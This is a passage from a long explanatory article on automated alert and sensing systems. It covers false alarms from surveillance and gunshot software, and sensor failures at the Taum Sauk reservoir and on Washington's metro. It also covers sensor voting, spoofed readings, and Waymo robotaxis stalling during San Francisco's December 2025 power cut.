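Getting an evacuation alert wrong has much more serious consequences. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles fires, a warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire went to phones across Los Angeles County, which has nearly 10 million residents. The danger was real, but almost everyone who received the warning was outside the area. *Sounding the Alarm* (2025), a report by Congressman Robert Garcia, found that county staff had selected the right area, but that the alert went out even though its location data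 had probably failed to upload because of a network disruption.

If even 1% of the county had left home, about 100,000 more people would have been on the roads that residents fleeing the fires needed. Unlike an earthquake warning, an evacuation order can usually wait a few seconds for a check. The software could have blocked any message that had no target area and prompted the operator to select the area again.

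## What happens when the abnormal reading is a person?

The false earthquake alert of December 2025 did very little harm to each person who received it. When a camera system raises a false alarm about a person, nearly all of the harm falls on that person. Police may stop them, search them or hold them at gunpoint. Someone has to decide what counts as abnormal before such a system can run.

### A list or a pattern

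Most cities start with a list of events to detect. Smart City Korea's *Korea's Smart City Solutions*, a government brochure that also advertises suppliers, lists wandering, collapse, intrusion, abandonment, arson and fighting. A learned model finds people and objects in the image, and the system often follows a rule for what to do about them. For intrusion, an engineer draws a zone on the camera picture, and the system raises an alert when the model finds a person inside it. For an abandoned bag, the system might raise an alert when nobody has stood beside it for a minute.

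The alternative to listing dangers in advance is to train a model on weeks of ordinary footage until it can predict what usually happens in a place. The software then scores how far each passer-by departs from the prediction and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. This can catch a danger that nobody thought to list, but the score measures only how rare the behaviour is. Suppose 50,000 people cross a square each day and the operator sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 0.1%. Staff will get about 50 alerts a day even if nothing dangerous happens. The system will flag someone practising cartwheels and miss a pickpocket who walks like everyone else.

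People who move differently from the majority will also trigger more alerts. If 100 of those 50,000 people use wheelchairs and account for 10 of the 50 alerts, the system flags 10% of wheelchair users and 0.08% of everyone else, though nobody intended it. People who sleep in a station or sell things on the pavement face the same problem. Training the model on more footage of these groups would help, but any that remain rare in the footage are likely to keep scoring high.

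A list avoids this problem only if its entries are specific. The Korean brochure defines wandering as one to three people wandering around a specific space, which describes both a burglar looking for an open window and a teenager waiting for a friend.

### The French trial

France tested the list approach at the 2024 Olympics and other large events. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse live surveillance footage for eight listed types of incident. The law banned facial recognition, and the software could only draw a person's attention to an image. No decision about anyone could rest on an alert alone, so this was a human-in-the-loop system.

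The best evidence is *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the Comité d'évaluation, which the law set up to judge the trial. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris metro operator RATP used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a system from Videtics. Both systems used models that did not learn during operation. The counts below cover the Olympics for RATP, the Paralympics for the police and 56 days of operation for SNCF.

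| Event | False alarms | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | RATP 324 of 1,546; SNCF 233 of 893 | Broadly satisfactory |
| Going the wrong way | Police 0 of 21 | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd too dense | RATP 41 of 346; police 42 of 401 | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Police 0 of 2 | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | RATP 151 of 193; SNCF 423 of 629 | Uneven |
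| Weapon | Cannes only, no count | Uneven |
| Fire | Police 3 of 7 | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Police dropped it after early tests | Very unsatisfactory |

The software did best at detecting events defined by position, such as a person on the wrong side of a line, and worst at those that depended on what an object was or why someone was lying down. In Cannes, it flagged outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose as weapons, and it once flagged the pavement as a fallen person. Car lights and fountains at sunset set off fire alerts.

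These counts need some caution because each operator counted differently. SNCF's figures are also inconsistent. It said that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts. But it counted only 660 over the whole 56 days, a period that appears to include the Games. The operators also made few checks for missed events, although the committee had asked them to test samples.

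Few of the correct alerts were useful. RATP's software raised 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, and staff passed 14 of them to the security control room. Many alerts of this kind concern maintenance workers who are supposed to be in the forbidden area. Of SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Games, 168 were false, 81 correctly identified things like cleaning equipment, and 21 were worth a closer look.

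The worst overload was at the Cannes film festival, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days. That is about two a minute, day and night, for the one officer on each shift. None of the 25,639 alarms that officers dealt with required anyone to go to the scene. The city later raised the alert threshold and chose better-placed cameras, which made the workload manageable. At the Christmas market, the system detected soldiers' rifles, which it had missed before, and a blunt sword won at a fairground stall. Police went to check the sword, the only such visit in any of the Cannes tests.

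### When the software sees a person as luggage

The committee found that the software sometimes classed people who were sitting or standing still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects. Homeless people spend more time than commuters sitting still in stations, often beside bags, so they would trigger this error more often even if the software were equally accurate for both groups.

The committee found no discriminatory use of the system, and the operators denied any bias. The committee based its finding largely on the operators' choice of stations and cameras, which depended on the size of events and the number of connecting lines. This does not show that errors fell equally on different groups, which would require comparing false alarms for each group. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, also warned that software could flag equipment disabled people need as a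 forbidden object.

The damage during the trial was small because a member of staff looked at the picture and saw a person. If the alert had automatically sent a bomb-disposal team, or a guard to clear the object away, a homeless person would have had to deal with them several times a week.

### The case for the cameras

SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. If 50 people were on duty and each could follow 20 pictures at once, they would see 1.4% of the footage. Without software, realistically nobody would be watching the other 98.6%. Smart City Korea makes the same argument for Seoul, which planned to convert about 160,000 cameras to AI by 2026 so that staff would see only the pictures that may need a response.

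There is some evidence of faster responses too. RATP halved the time between an alert and staff intervening, according to the Comité d'évaluation. SNCF's alerts led staff to a person in a closed tunnel and another on the tracks at the Gare du Nord. These are the most convincing cases because the person flagged was the one in danger, and staff could save their life by reaching them.

The committee counted only one police intervention that would not have happened without the software, and seven at SNCF, four of them during the Olympics and Paralympics. Defenders can fairly say that Paris was full of police that summer, so there was less for the software to add. The police found it most useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it covered a large uninhabited island that had no permanent patrols and was near the competition site.

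An alert is also useful only if someone can respond in time. SNCF did not use the software in stations where the nearest guard was several minutes away, because a person crossing the tracks would be gone or dead before help arrived. The system therefore works best where there are too few staff to watch everything but enough to reach the scene quickly.

### What France decided

The trial's original authorisation ran until 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because it was unrelated to the original bill, as the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. The ruling was procedural and did not decide the merits of the technology. A Sénat report found the trial's results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning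 it, and favoured more testing.

A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then set a new end date for the trial of 31 December 2027. In December 2025, *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed ending the trial a year earlier, but the amendment failed. By May 2026, senators were debating an article in the *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (Sénat, 2026) that would extend and widen the trial. In June, the National Assembly's law committee deleted the article by adopting *Amendement n° CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026). The government asked the full National Assembly to restore the article and let the trial run until the end of 2030. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues wanted to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system works.

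They have a point, since the committee itself said its findings could not settle whether AI surveillance is worthwhile in general. But another three years would help only if the operators also measured what the software misses, for example by leaving test bags in stations.

### A crisp packet near Baltimore

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of crisps. He told The Baltimore Banner that police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and they found the empty packet.

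The school's cameras run Omnilert, a learned system that looks for guns. Trained staff are supposed to check each alert, and they did. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06pm | Two school safety managers and a police liaison officer review it and cancel it |
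| 7:17pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23pm | The first officer arrives |

The reviewers quickly made the right decision, but it had no effect because the system had already sent the alert to other people. Fifteen people received it, ten of them in the police department, according to an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education that The Baltimore Banner reported in November. The school system says these copies were only for awareness. But a principal who receives a picture of a student apparently holding a gun is unlikely to treat it as background information.

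The cancellation came as a separate text message. The principal opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image, and investigators found that zooming in could cause a user to overlook the message. The principal also tried to reach safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The alert reached the officers as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no indication that three people had already dismissed it.

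The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the same app and training staff twice a year. Training would help, especially as the school system could not produce attendance records for its earlier sessions, but changing the software would be more dependable. The software could hold each alert until a reviewer confirms it, which would have caused a two-minute delay that evening. If that is too long when the gun is real, the software could send the alert immediately, then replace the picture on every phone with the word "cancelled" as soon as the reviewers reject it.

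Accounts of what the software detected differ. The company blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the packet. The inspector general found that the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered the alert. The school system says all alerts are based on objects, not individuals, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. That is weak evidence, because a system can make more errors for one group without recording who belongs to it. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no one can determine by inspecting the software.

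The school system has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. As with earthquakes, an alarm for something very rare will usually be false or harmless. The superintendent defended the alert system after the incident, Government Technology reported. A county councilman said officials had shown him cases where it helped prevent bad outcomes, but the school system's statement includes no details or count of such cases.

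### Gunshots, and how to count a false alarm

Acoustic gunshot detectors use microphones on roofs and lamp posts. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang a second before another, the source is about 340 metres closer to the first. With several microphones, the software can work out where the sound came from. It then has to distinguish a shot from a firework or a backfiring engine.

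Cities struggle to measure how often gunshot detection systems are right, because the sound is over before anyone arrives. Officers may find cartridge cases, a victim or a witness. If they find nothing, the sound may have been a firework, or a shot from a revolver, which keeps its spent cases. Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts in a year. Officers find evidence of a shooting in 150 cases, and the police report 30 alerts to the vendor as mistakes. The city can say that 15% of the alerts were confirmed, while the vendor can claim 97% accuracy from the same records. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. To narrow it down, the city could set off blanks and fireworks at known times and places and check the alerts against that record.

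Even if most of the 850 unconfirmed alerts were triggered by real shots, officers would have arrived at 850 places expecting a gun and found no evidence of one. Anyone standing there would have been in much the same position as Taki Allen.

### Sending someone automatically

A system could also skip the reviewer and send the alert's location straight to a drone or a patrol. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the police combined the software with drones to check alerts faster. A drone used this way is a second sensor, and if the alert is false, it has wasted some battery and filmed a few people who were doing nothing wrong. An armed patrol that arrives before anyone has checked the alert may hurt someone. By the rule for earthquake alarms, a drone can therefore be worth sending on an alert that is probably false, while sending armed officers requires much better evidence.

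Airport Technology reports that Simon Zhou, the Huawei vice-president who praised Longgang's typhoon agent, also described a completely autonomous procedure for detecting and dealing with unlicensed street traders in Shenzhen. Like his typhoon figures, this is a seller's claim with no outside check, and the article has only one sentence about it. "Dealing with" a trader could mean playing a recorded warning, issuing a fine or sending an officer, and only sending an officer would involve a person in the decision.

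A camera can detect a stall but not whether the trader has a licence. The system would need either to check a register using facial recognition, which the French law forbade, or to treat anyone selling in a certain spot as unlicensed. In the second case, a licensed trader who sets up a few metres outside her pitch could lose a day's income to a false alarm, and she would need a person with the authority to reverse it.

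## What happens when the sensors miss a real danger?

When sensors miss a real danger, no alarm sounds, and the system's log may look like that of any quiet day until the damage is done. False alarms are easier to discover because the people they harm, such as a trader who loses a day's income, can complain. Sensors missed real dangers at a reservoir in Missouri in 2005 and on Washington's metro in 2009. Both systems followed fixed rules and had no learned model or AI agent. The reservoir belonged to a power company, but cities use the same kinds of gauges, controllers and pumps to fill tanks and basins.

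### The reservoir that read four feet low

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant that usually pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir at night and lets it run back down through turbines when demand for electricity is high. A ring-shaped rockfill dam with a 10-foot concrete wall on top held the water. The reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water, so it would overflow unless a person or a controller stopped the pumps in time. Operators ran the plant remotely from a control centre at another dam.

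In autumn 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane to reduce leaks and replaced the level instruments. The new instruments were three pressure gauges that hung deep in the water inside plastic pipes. Water pressure increases with depth, so the controller could calculate the water level from each gauge, and it averaged the three results. The company had anchored the old instruments to the concrete. To avoid bolt holes in the new membrane, it attached the pipes to steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom of the reservoir.

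The pipes came loose and bent, probably because of the flow from the pumps. The gauges' cables were fixed at the top of the wall, so each bend pulled the gauges upwards. A gauge that rises 4 feet has 4 feet less water above it, so the controller calculates a water level 4 feet too low. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) investigated the failure for FERC, the US federal energy regulator. The estimates in their report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, imply an error of about this size on the last night.

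| Level | Elevation in feet | Compared with the lowest part of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reading when the last pump stopped | 1593.7 | 3.3 below |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 1594.0 | 3.0 below |
| Backup probes as first installed | 1596.0 and 1596.2 | 1.0 and 0.8 below |
| Lowest part of the wall | 1597.0 | – |
| Backup probes after the failure | About 1597.4 and 1597.7 | 0.4 and 0.7 above |
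| Likely true water level | 1597.4 to 1597.7 | 0.4 to 0.7 above |

Late on 13 December 2005, with both pumps running, the reading stayed flat for 12 minutes when it should have risen about 2 feet. The most likely explanation is that the gauges themselves were rising as fast as the water. At 4.39am the controller stopped one pump as planned, at a reading of 1591.6. By about 5.07am water was running over the lowest part of the wall. At 5.15am an operator stopped the last pump by hand, following instructions to do so just before the automatic stop. The operator relied on the same false reading as the controller, so the manual stop gave no extra protection.

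The reservoir wall gave way at almost the same moment. Water falling from the top had dug out the supporting rockfill in about six minutes, according to Rogers and Watkins in *Overview of the Taum Sauk Pumped Storage Power Plant Upper Reservoir Failure*. Some 5.4 million cubic metres of water escaped within about 25 minutes and ran through a state park and its campground. Nobody died, but the same flood on a summer night could have hit a full campsite. The operator logged abnormal readings at 5.38am, three minutes before someone called the county's emergency line about water on a highway.

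### Why the backup did not stop the pump

Two probes on the wall should have stopped the pumps if the gauges failed. Water touching a probe completes an electrical circuit, so the probes did not depend on pressure. Hendron and colleagues call them a good second line of defence in concept, but the settings changed within weeks.

On 30 November 2004 the lower probe stopped a pump while the gauges showed only 1595.0. The next day a consulting engineer raised the lower probe and added a one-minute delay to prevent such interruptions. By February 2005 he had also changed the logic so that both probes, rather than either one, had to be wet to stop a pump. He later said he did this for consistency. By the end of September the probes were 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall. The investigators never found out when or why someone had raised them that far, although an internal email suggests the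 aim was to stop waves from tripping the pumps.

The upper probe's height made sense for the wall beside it, where the top was at 1598.0. But the dam had settled unevenly over 40 years, and 33 sections of the wall were now lower than the probe, so water would pour over them before it reached the probe.

The probes' height contributed more to the failure than the delay or the new logic. One pump raised the water by about a foot every 15 minutes. If the probes had stayed at 1596.0 and 1596.2 feet, both would have been wet when the water reached 1596.2, and the pump would have stopped a minute later, with the water still about 9 inches below the lowest part of the wall. With the probes at their final height, even the original logic would have stopped the pump too late, because the lower probe was about 5 inches above the lowest part of the wall.

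The investigators also found that a programming error in September 2005 had disconnected one of the pumps from the probes. The error had no effect on the night of the failure because that pump had already stopped.

### Three months of warnings

On Sunday 25 September 2005, as the remains of Hurricane Rita passed through, workers saw water pouring over the wall, and one of them compared it to Niagara Falls. Rogers and Watkins note that normally nobody would have been there on a Sunday morning. The next day the engineering society IEEE honoured the plant, partly because it was the first hydroelectric plant to run remotely with nobody on site.

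People first blamed the wind for the overflow. Two days later, with no waves, staff found the water 4 inches from the top of the wall while the gauges showed 1596. They removed one gauge that disagreed with the other two and added 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two. According to newspaper accounts that Rogers and Watkins cite, the plant's operator warned his supervisors by email that overflowing the reservoir was "an absolute 'NO-NO'" and could destroy the dam.

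In early October, staff saw the bent pipes and realized they were making the readings too low. They lowered the automatic stop for the last pump from 1596 to 1594 feet. This would have been enough if the error had stayed below 2 feet, but the pipes kept moving.

Another pressure gauge, in the power station below, could have revealed this. It was less precise, but it was not in the bent pipes. On the morning of 13 December, with the pumps off, it showed the water 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir gauges did. Anyone who had compared the two readings would have had almost a day to act. Hendron and colleagues also found that hardly anyone checked the water level by eye.

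The company had the materials for a repair by 23 November but had trouble booking a diver. Rogers and Watkins, citing FERC's investigators, say the company postponed the permanent repair until spring maintenance to avoid another shutdown. Shutdowns had become more expensive because deregulation of the electricity market had made it profitable to run the plant around 300 days a year, up from about 100.

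AmerenUE settled with the regulator in October 2006, neither admitting nor denying the alleged violations. It agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty and $5 million for improvements at or near the plant (FERC, 2006). The allegations included raising the probes without approval and, according to Modern Power Systems, failing to report conditions affecting the plant's safety. ENN's *Ameren to Pay Largest Fine in FERC History for Missouri Reservoir Collapse* puts FERC's largest earlier fine at $500,000 and quotes the agency's chairman saying that the incident "could have been avoided". The chairman of Ameren, AmerenUE's parent company, said it had accepted full responsibility from the start.

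### The train that disappeared

Washington's metro detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter at one end of a section of track sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. The system treats the section as empty if the receiver gets the signal and as occupied if it doesn't. This design is careful because a broken cable also blocks the signal, which makes the system hold trains back from an empty section.

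*Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes this failure. The electronics for a 225-metre section of track near Fort Totten station had started to produce a stray signal that reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails, so a train could not divert it. The stray signal was similar enough to the real one that the system treated the section as empty when a train was on it.

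The missed detections began on 17 June 2009, after a crew replaced a trackside part and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get the circuit working. For five days the circuit missed almost every train. An undetected train receives no speed command, so it begins slowing to a stop. Most trains were moving fast enough to coast into the next section, where the system detected them and they continued.

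On 22 June a train entered the section slowly because of congestion and stopped with its whole length inside it. The train behind, which was under automatic control, had also stopped. At 4.57pm the system detected nothing on the track ahead and commanded the second train to go at 55 mph. Less than a minute later, the second train hit the first, killing nine people, including the second train's operator. Another 52 people went to hospital.

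The software that set the speeds used only the current state of each section, so it did not account for a train that had entered and never left. The control centre's display followed trains from section to section, but it also generated about 8,000 alarms a week about faulty track circuits, or one every 76 seconds. The metro classed these as minor, so the software deleted any that nobody had acknowledged after 60 seconds. If every trace of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the software removed that train from the display without an alarm. It did this more than 1,000 times a week to clear trains that had never existed.

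The metro hid false alarms to keep their number manageable, but this also hid alarms from cases where the system had really lost track of a train. About 100 of the roughly 3,000 track circuits caused most of the alarms. Repairing those circuits would have reduced the number of alarms on the controllers' screens without hiding any.

The metro had also had a warning in June 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains and two operators had to brake by hand. They estimated stopping about 50 and 20 feet from the train ahead. Records later showed that the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

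After the Rosslyn incident, the metro's engineers introduced a better test. Technicians normally laid a metal connector across the rails near one end of a section to imitate a train. The new test repeated this in the middle, where a circuit could fail even though it worked at the ends. None of the technicians whom NTSB interviewed after the 2009 collision knew the new procedure. At Fort Totten, maintenance technicians ran the old test on 17 June, and the circuit passed. After the collision, investigators put a connector in the middle of the section, and the circuit did not detect it. (The leader of the crew that replaced the part said she had tested three places successfully, but the records could not confirm this.)

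### How many sensors should have to agree?

Voting is a rule for how many redundant sensors must agree before a system acts. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers, independently of the others. If either of two sensors can trigger the action, the system misses a danger only when both sensors do:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

If both must agree, one miss is enough to prevent the action:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

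With three sensors, of which two must agree, the system fails when at least two of them miss:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to false alarms. Suppose each sensor at a pumping station also raises a false alarm on 1% of nights.

| Rule | Dangers missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | About 4 a year |
| Either of two | 0.01% | About 7 a year |
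| Both of two | 1.99% | One in 27 years |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | One in 9 years |

The change at Taum Sauk meant that the pumps stopped only when both probes detected danger, rather than when either did. On these figures, a change like that nearly eliminates needless stops but makes a missed danger 199 times as likely. It was a bad decision, because a needless stop would have lost part of a night's pumping, while a missed danger could destroy the dam. Adding a third probe and stopping the pumps when any two detected danger would have prevented most of the needless stops and kept misses rare.

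### When sensors fail together

The calculation leaves out common-cause failures. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a single power supply, accounts for 10% of each sensor's misses. The shared cause alone makes the system miss 0.1% of dangers. The other 0.9% of misses remain independent, so with either of two sensors the total is:

0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

The second sensor now cuts missed dangers by a factor of about nine, instead of a hundred. A system that acts when two out of three sensors detect a danger misses about 0.12% of dangers. Even with ten sensors, any of which could trigger the action, the system would still miss 0.1% because a shared cause can make all the sensors fail together. A shared cause can also produce false alarms, as a bad data link did at ShakeAlert.

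To get below 0.1%, engineers have to remove the shared cause or add a sensor that it doesn't affect. At Taum Sauk almost all the risk was shared. The three gauges depended on the same kind of loose support, and both probes were too high for the same reason. The gauge in the power station was useful because it was somewhere else. A fourth gauge in another loose pipe would have added little.

### How long a hidden fault lasts

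The 1% in these examples depends partly on maintenance. A hidden fault lasts until someone finds it or a real danger exposes it. Suppose a sensor develops such a fault once every ten years on average. If a technician tests it once a year, each fault lasts six months on average, and the sensor is not working 5% of the time. Testing it every ten weeks reduces this to about 1%.

More frequent testing helps only if the test can reveal the fault. Technicians at Fort Totten could have repeated the old test every day without finding the problem. At Taum Sauk, contractors lowered the probes into the water in February 2005 and the alarm worked. The test showed that the probes reacted to water, but not whether the water would reach them before it ran over the wall.

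Drift, a gradual growth in a sensor's error, is harder to notice than a dead sensor because every reading still looks reasonable. A fixed correction, such as the 0.4 feet used at Taum Sauk, works only if the drift has stopped. After a correction, someone needs to keep comparing the sensor with an independent measurement and shut the system down if the gap grows.

### False readings sent on purpose

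An intruder can hide a real danger by sending false readings that are steady and agree with one another. Voting among sensors offers little protection when they all use one network or password, because a single break-in can then falsify all of them. Rejecting implausible readings, such as a water level that stays flat while two pumps are running, catches careless attacks, but a careful attacker would make the false level rise at the expected rate.

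Researchers have shown that traffic systems can accept false sensor data. In 2014 the security researcher Cesar Cerrudo reported that a widely used type of wireless road sensor sent its readings without encryption, and that the equipment receiving them did not verify where they came from. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues simulated an experimental US system that times traffic lights using the positions cars report by radio. In the simulation, false reports from a single car could make traffic 23.4% worse than if the city had never installed the system. SCOOT and SCATS, which use detectors in the road, do not have this particular weakness.

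Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014), in *Green Lights Forever*, tested real traffic signals in Michigan with the road agency's permission. They could change the lights because the radio network had no encryption and the equipment still had its default passwords. They could not give conflicting directions a green light at the same time, because a separate safety unit in each roadside cabinet switches the junction to flashing red if that happens. An attacker could still cause serious traffic jams. The researchers recommended encryption, firewalls and new passwords, all of which were already available.

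Intruders can also bypass the sensors and send a false command. Late on 7 April 2017, someone set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens. Officials said the intruder did it by radio. The sirens sounded repeatedly for about an hour and a half, and thousands of people called 911, so callers with real emergencies waited longer for an answer. The city then added encryption to the system.

In April 2025 intruders fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, releasing roughly 500 extra litres of water a second for about four hours before anyone noticed. The river could easily carry that much, and nobody was hurt. The operator suspected that the intruders got in through a weak password on an internet-accessible control panel, and in August the head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. Stronger passwords and keeping such panels off the public internet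 make this kind of intrusion harder. A downstream flow meter with its own alarm and a separate connection could have alerted the operator within minutes, whether an intruder or a fault had opened the valve.

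## What happens when conditions fall outside the design or one failure spreads?

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. No intruder was involved, and the sensors on Waymo's driverless taxis still worked. The cars use learned models to interpret the street, and they usually recognised that the signals were dark. Many stopped and waited anyway, because the company had not planned for so many dark signals at once.

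### Why the cars waited

When a traffic signal is dark, a Waymo car should treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes the car first requests confirmation from a remote employee that it can go, which makes the system human-in-the-loop for that decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

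The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and replies slowed, according to Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Cars that had asked for help stayed where they were until someone answered. The company suspended its service at about 5.55pm.

A small overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so every car gets a quick reply. If a blackout raises the number to 50, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach an employee. Cars normally need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, but during the power cut hundreds of them sent the same request on the same evening.

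Between noon and 11pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. That count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how often dark signals were the cause. After more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

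*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, on a day when they received over 40% more emergency calls than usual. Suspending the service did not clear the streets, since most of the reports came between 6pm and 8pm.

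Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. But at 2.20pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The evidence supports him. Stopping is reasonable when one car can't resolve a situation on a quiet street, but someone at the company needed to notice that hundreds of cars were about to stop at the same time.

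### What the company and the regulators changed

Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager went further, saying that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote staff about dark signals at all.

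This change should prevent a repeat of the same queue, but it also removes a safety check when streets are darker and more chaotic than usual. Judging that trade-off requires knowing how often remote staff had told a car not to go, a number Waymo's statements don't include. The change also applies only to power cuts. After an earthquake, the signals might work while rubble blocks the road and the phone network is down, so a car could need help and have no way to get it.

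Waymo called the outage a novel challenge. SFMTA replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen and that companies should plan for them. It also cited an earlier emergency, in June 2025, when dispatchers needed five calls and 38 minutes on the hotline, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

The city asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue that its rulemaking needed to address. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that San Francisco's supervisors were not reassured at their hearing in March.

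Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles was already drafting rules for remote drivers. It updated its driverless-car regulations on 28 April 2026, and a California State Assembly briefing (2026) lists the collection of operating data and new enforcement tools among the main changes.

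### Why learned controllers are exposed

Gaps in a learned controller are harder to spot than gaps in a fixed rule like the underpass threshold. The controller's behaviour comes from the situations in its training, and outside them it may produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

Engineers can train a traffic signal controller by reinforcement learning. The software controls the signals at a simulated junction, tries different timings, and receives a higher score when cars wait less. Over many simulated days, it learns which timings score well for each pattern of detector readings.

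Suppose the simulated junction has one detector on each of its four approaches, and the detectors never fail. A count of zero always means an empty road, so the controller learns to give that approach no green light. One evening the real northern detector breaks and reports zero. Six cars a minute arrive from the north and face a permanent red light. After ten minutes, 60 cars are waiting, but the junction is running well according to the controller's data.

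An old fixed plan would have handled this better. If it gave the northern approach 25 seconds of green in every 100-second cycle, and one car crossed every two seconds, 12 cars could get through per cycle, more than the 10 that would arrive.

The remedies for a single dead detector are fairly simple. The detector can report "no data" instead of zero, engineers can switch off random detectors during training, and the roadside controller can force a green after two minutes of red. A language model can also read a message saying that the northern detector has failed, but it still has to estimate how many cars are there.

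Detector failures in a real city can share a cause. A power cut or a broken data link can disable every detector in a district at once. If the controller was trained with only one or two detectors missing, its training did not cover this situation. Unusual traffic causes the same problem even when every detector works. A controller trained on commuter traffic has learned that roads out of the city are quiet at 3am, which is false during an evacuation.

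SCOOT has a fallback for dead detectors, so a city that wants to replace it with a learned controller should compare the two with the same detectors broken and the same surge in traffic. A comparison on normal days would leave out the conditions in which the learned controller is most likely to do worse.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

Many small automatic decisions can also combine to cause a disaster. On 28 April 2025, at 12.33pm, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years, and the first caused by excessive voltage. The protection systems involved followed fixed rules and used no learned model or AI agent.

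Voltage is a little like pressure in a water pipe, and too much of it damages equipment. Grid operators control it largely with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Power plants lower the voltage when they absorb reactive power, and power lines raise it when they carry little electricity.

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid had twice started to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the oscillations. But the lines now carried less electricity, so the voltage rose, though still within the permitted range.

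Then several large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in total. Under Spanish rules, such plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved the reactive power it absorbed. The plants were therefore doing less to hold the voltage down while it was rising.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an analysis of the panel's 472-page report, gives the sequence:

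| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, 928 MW |
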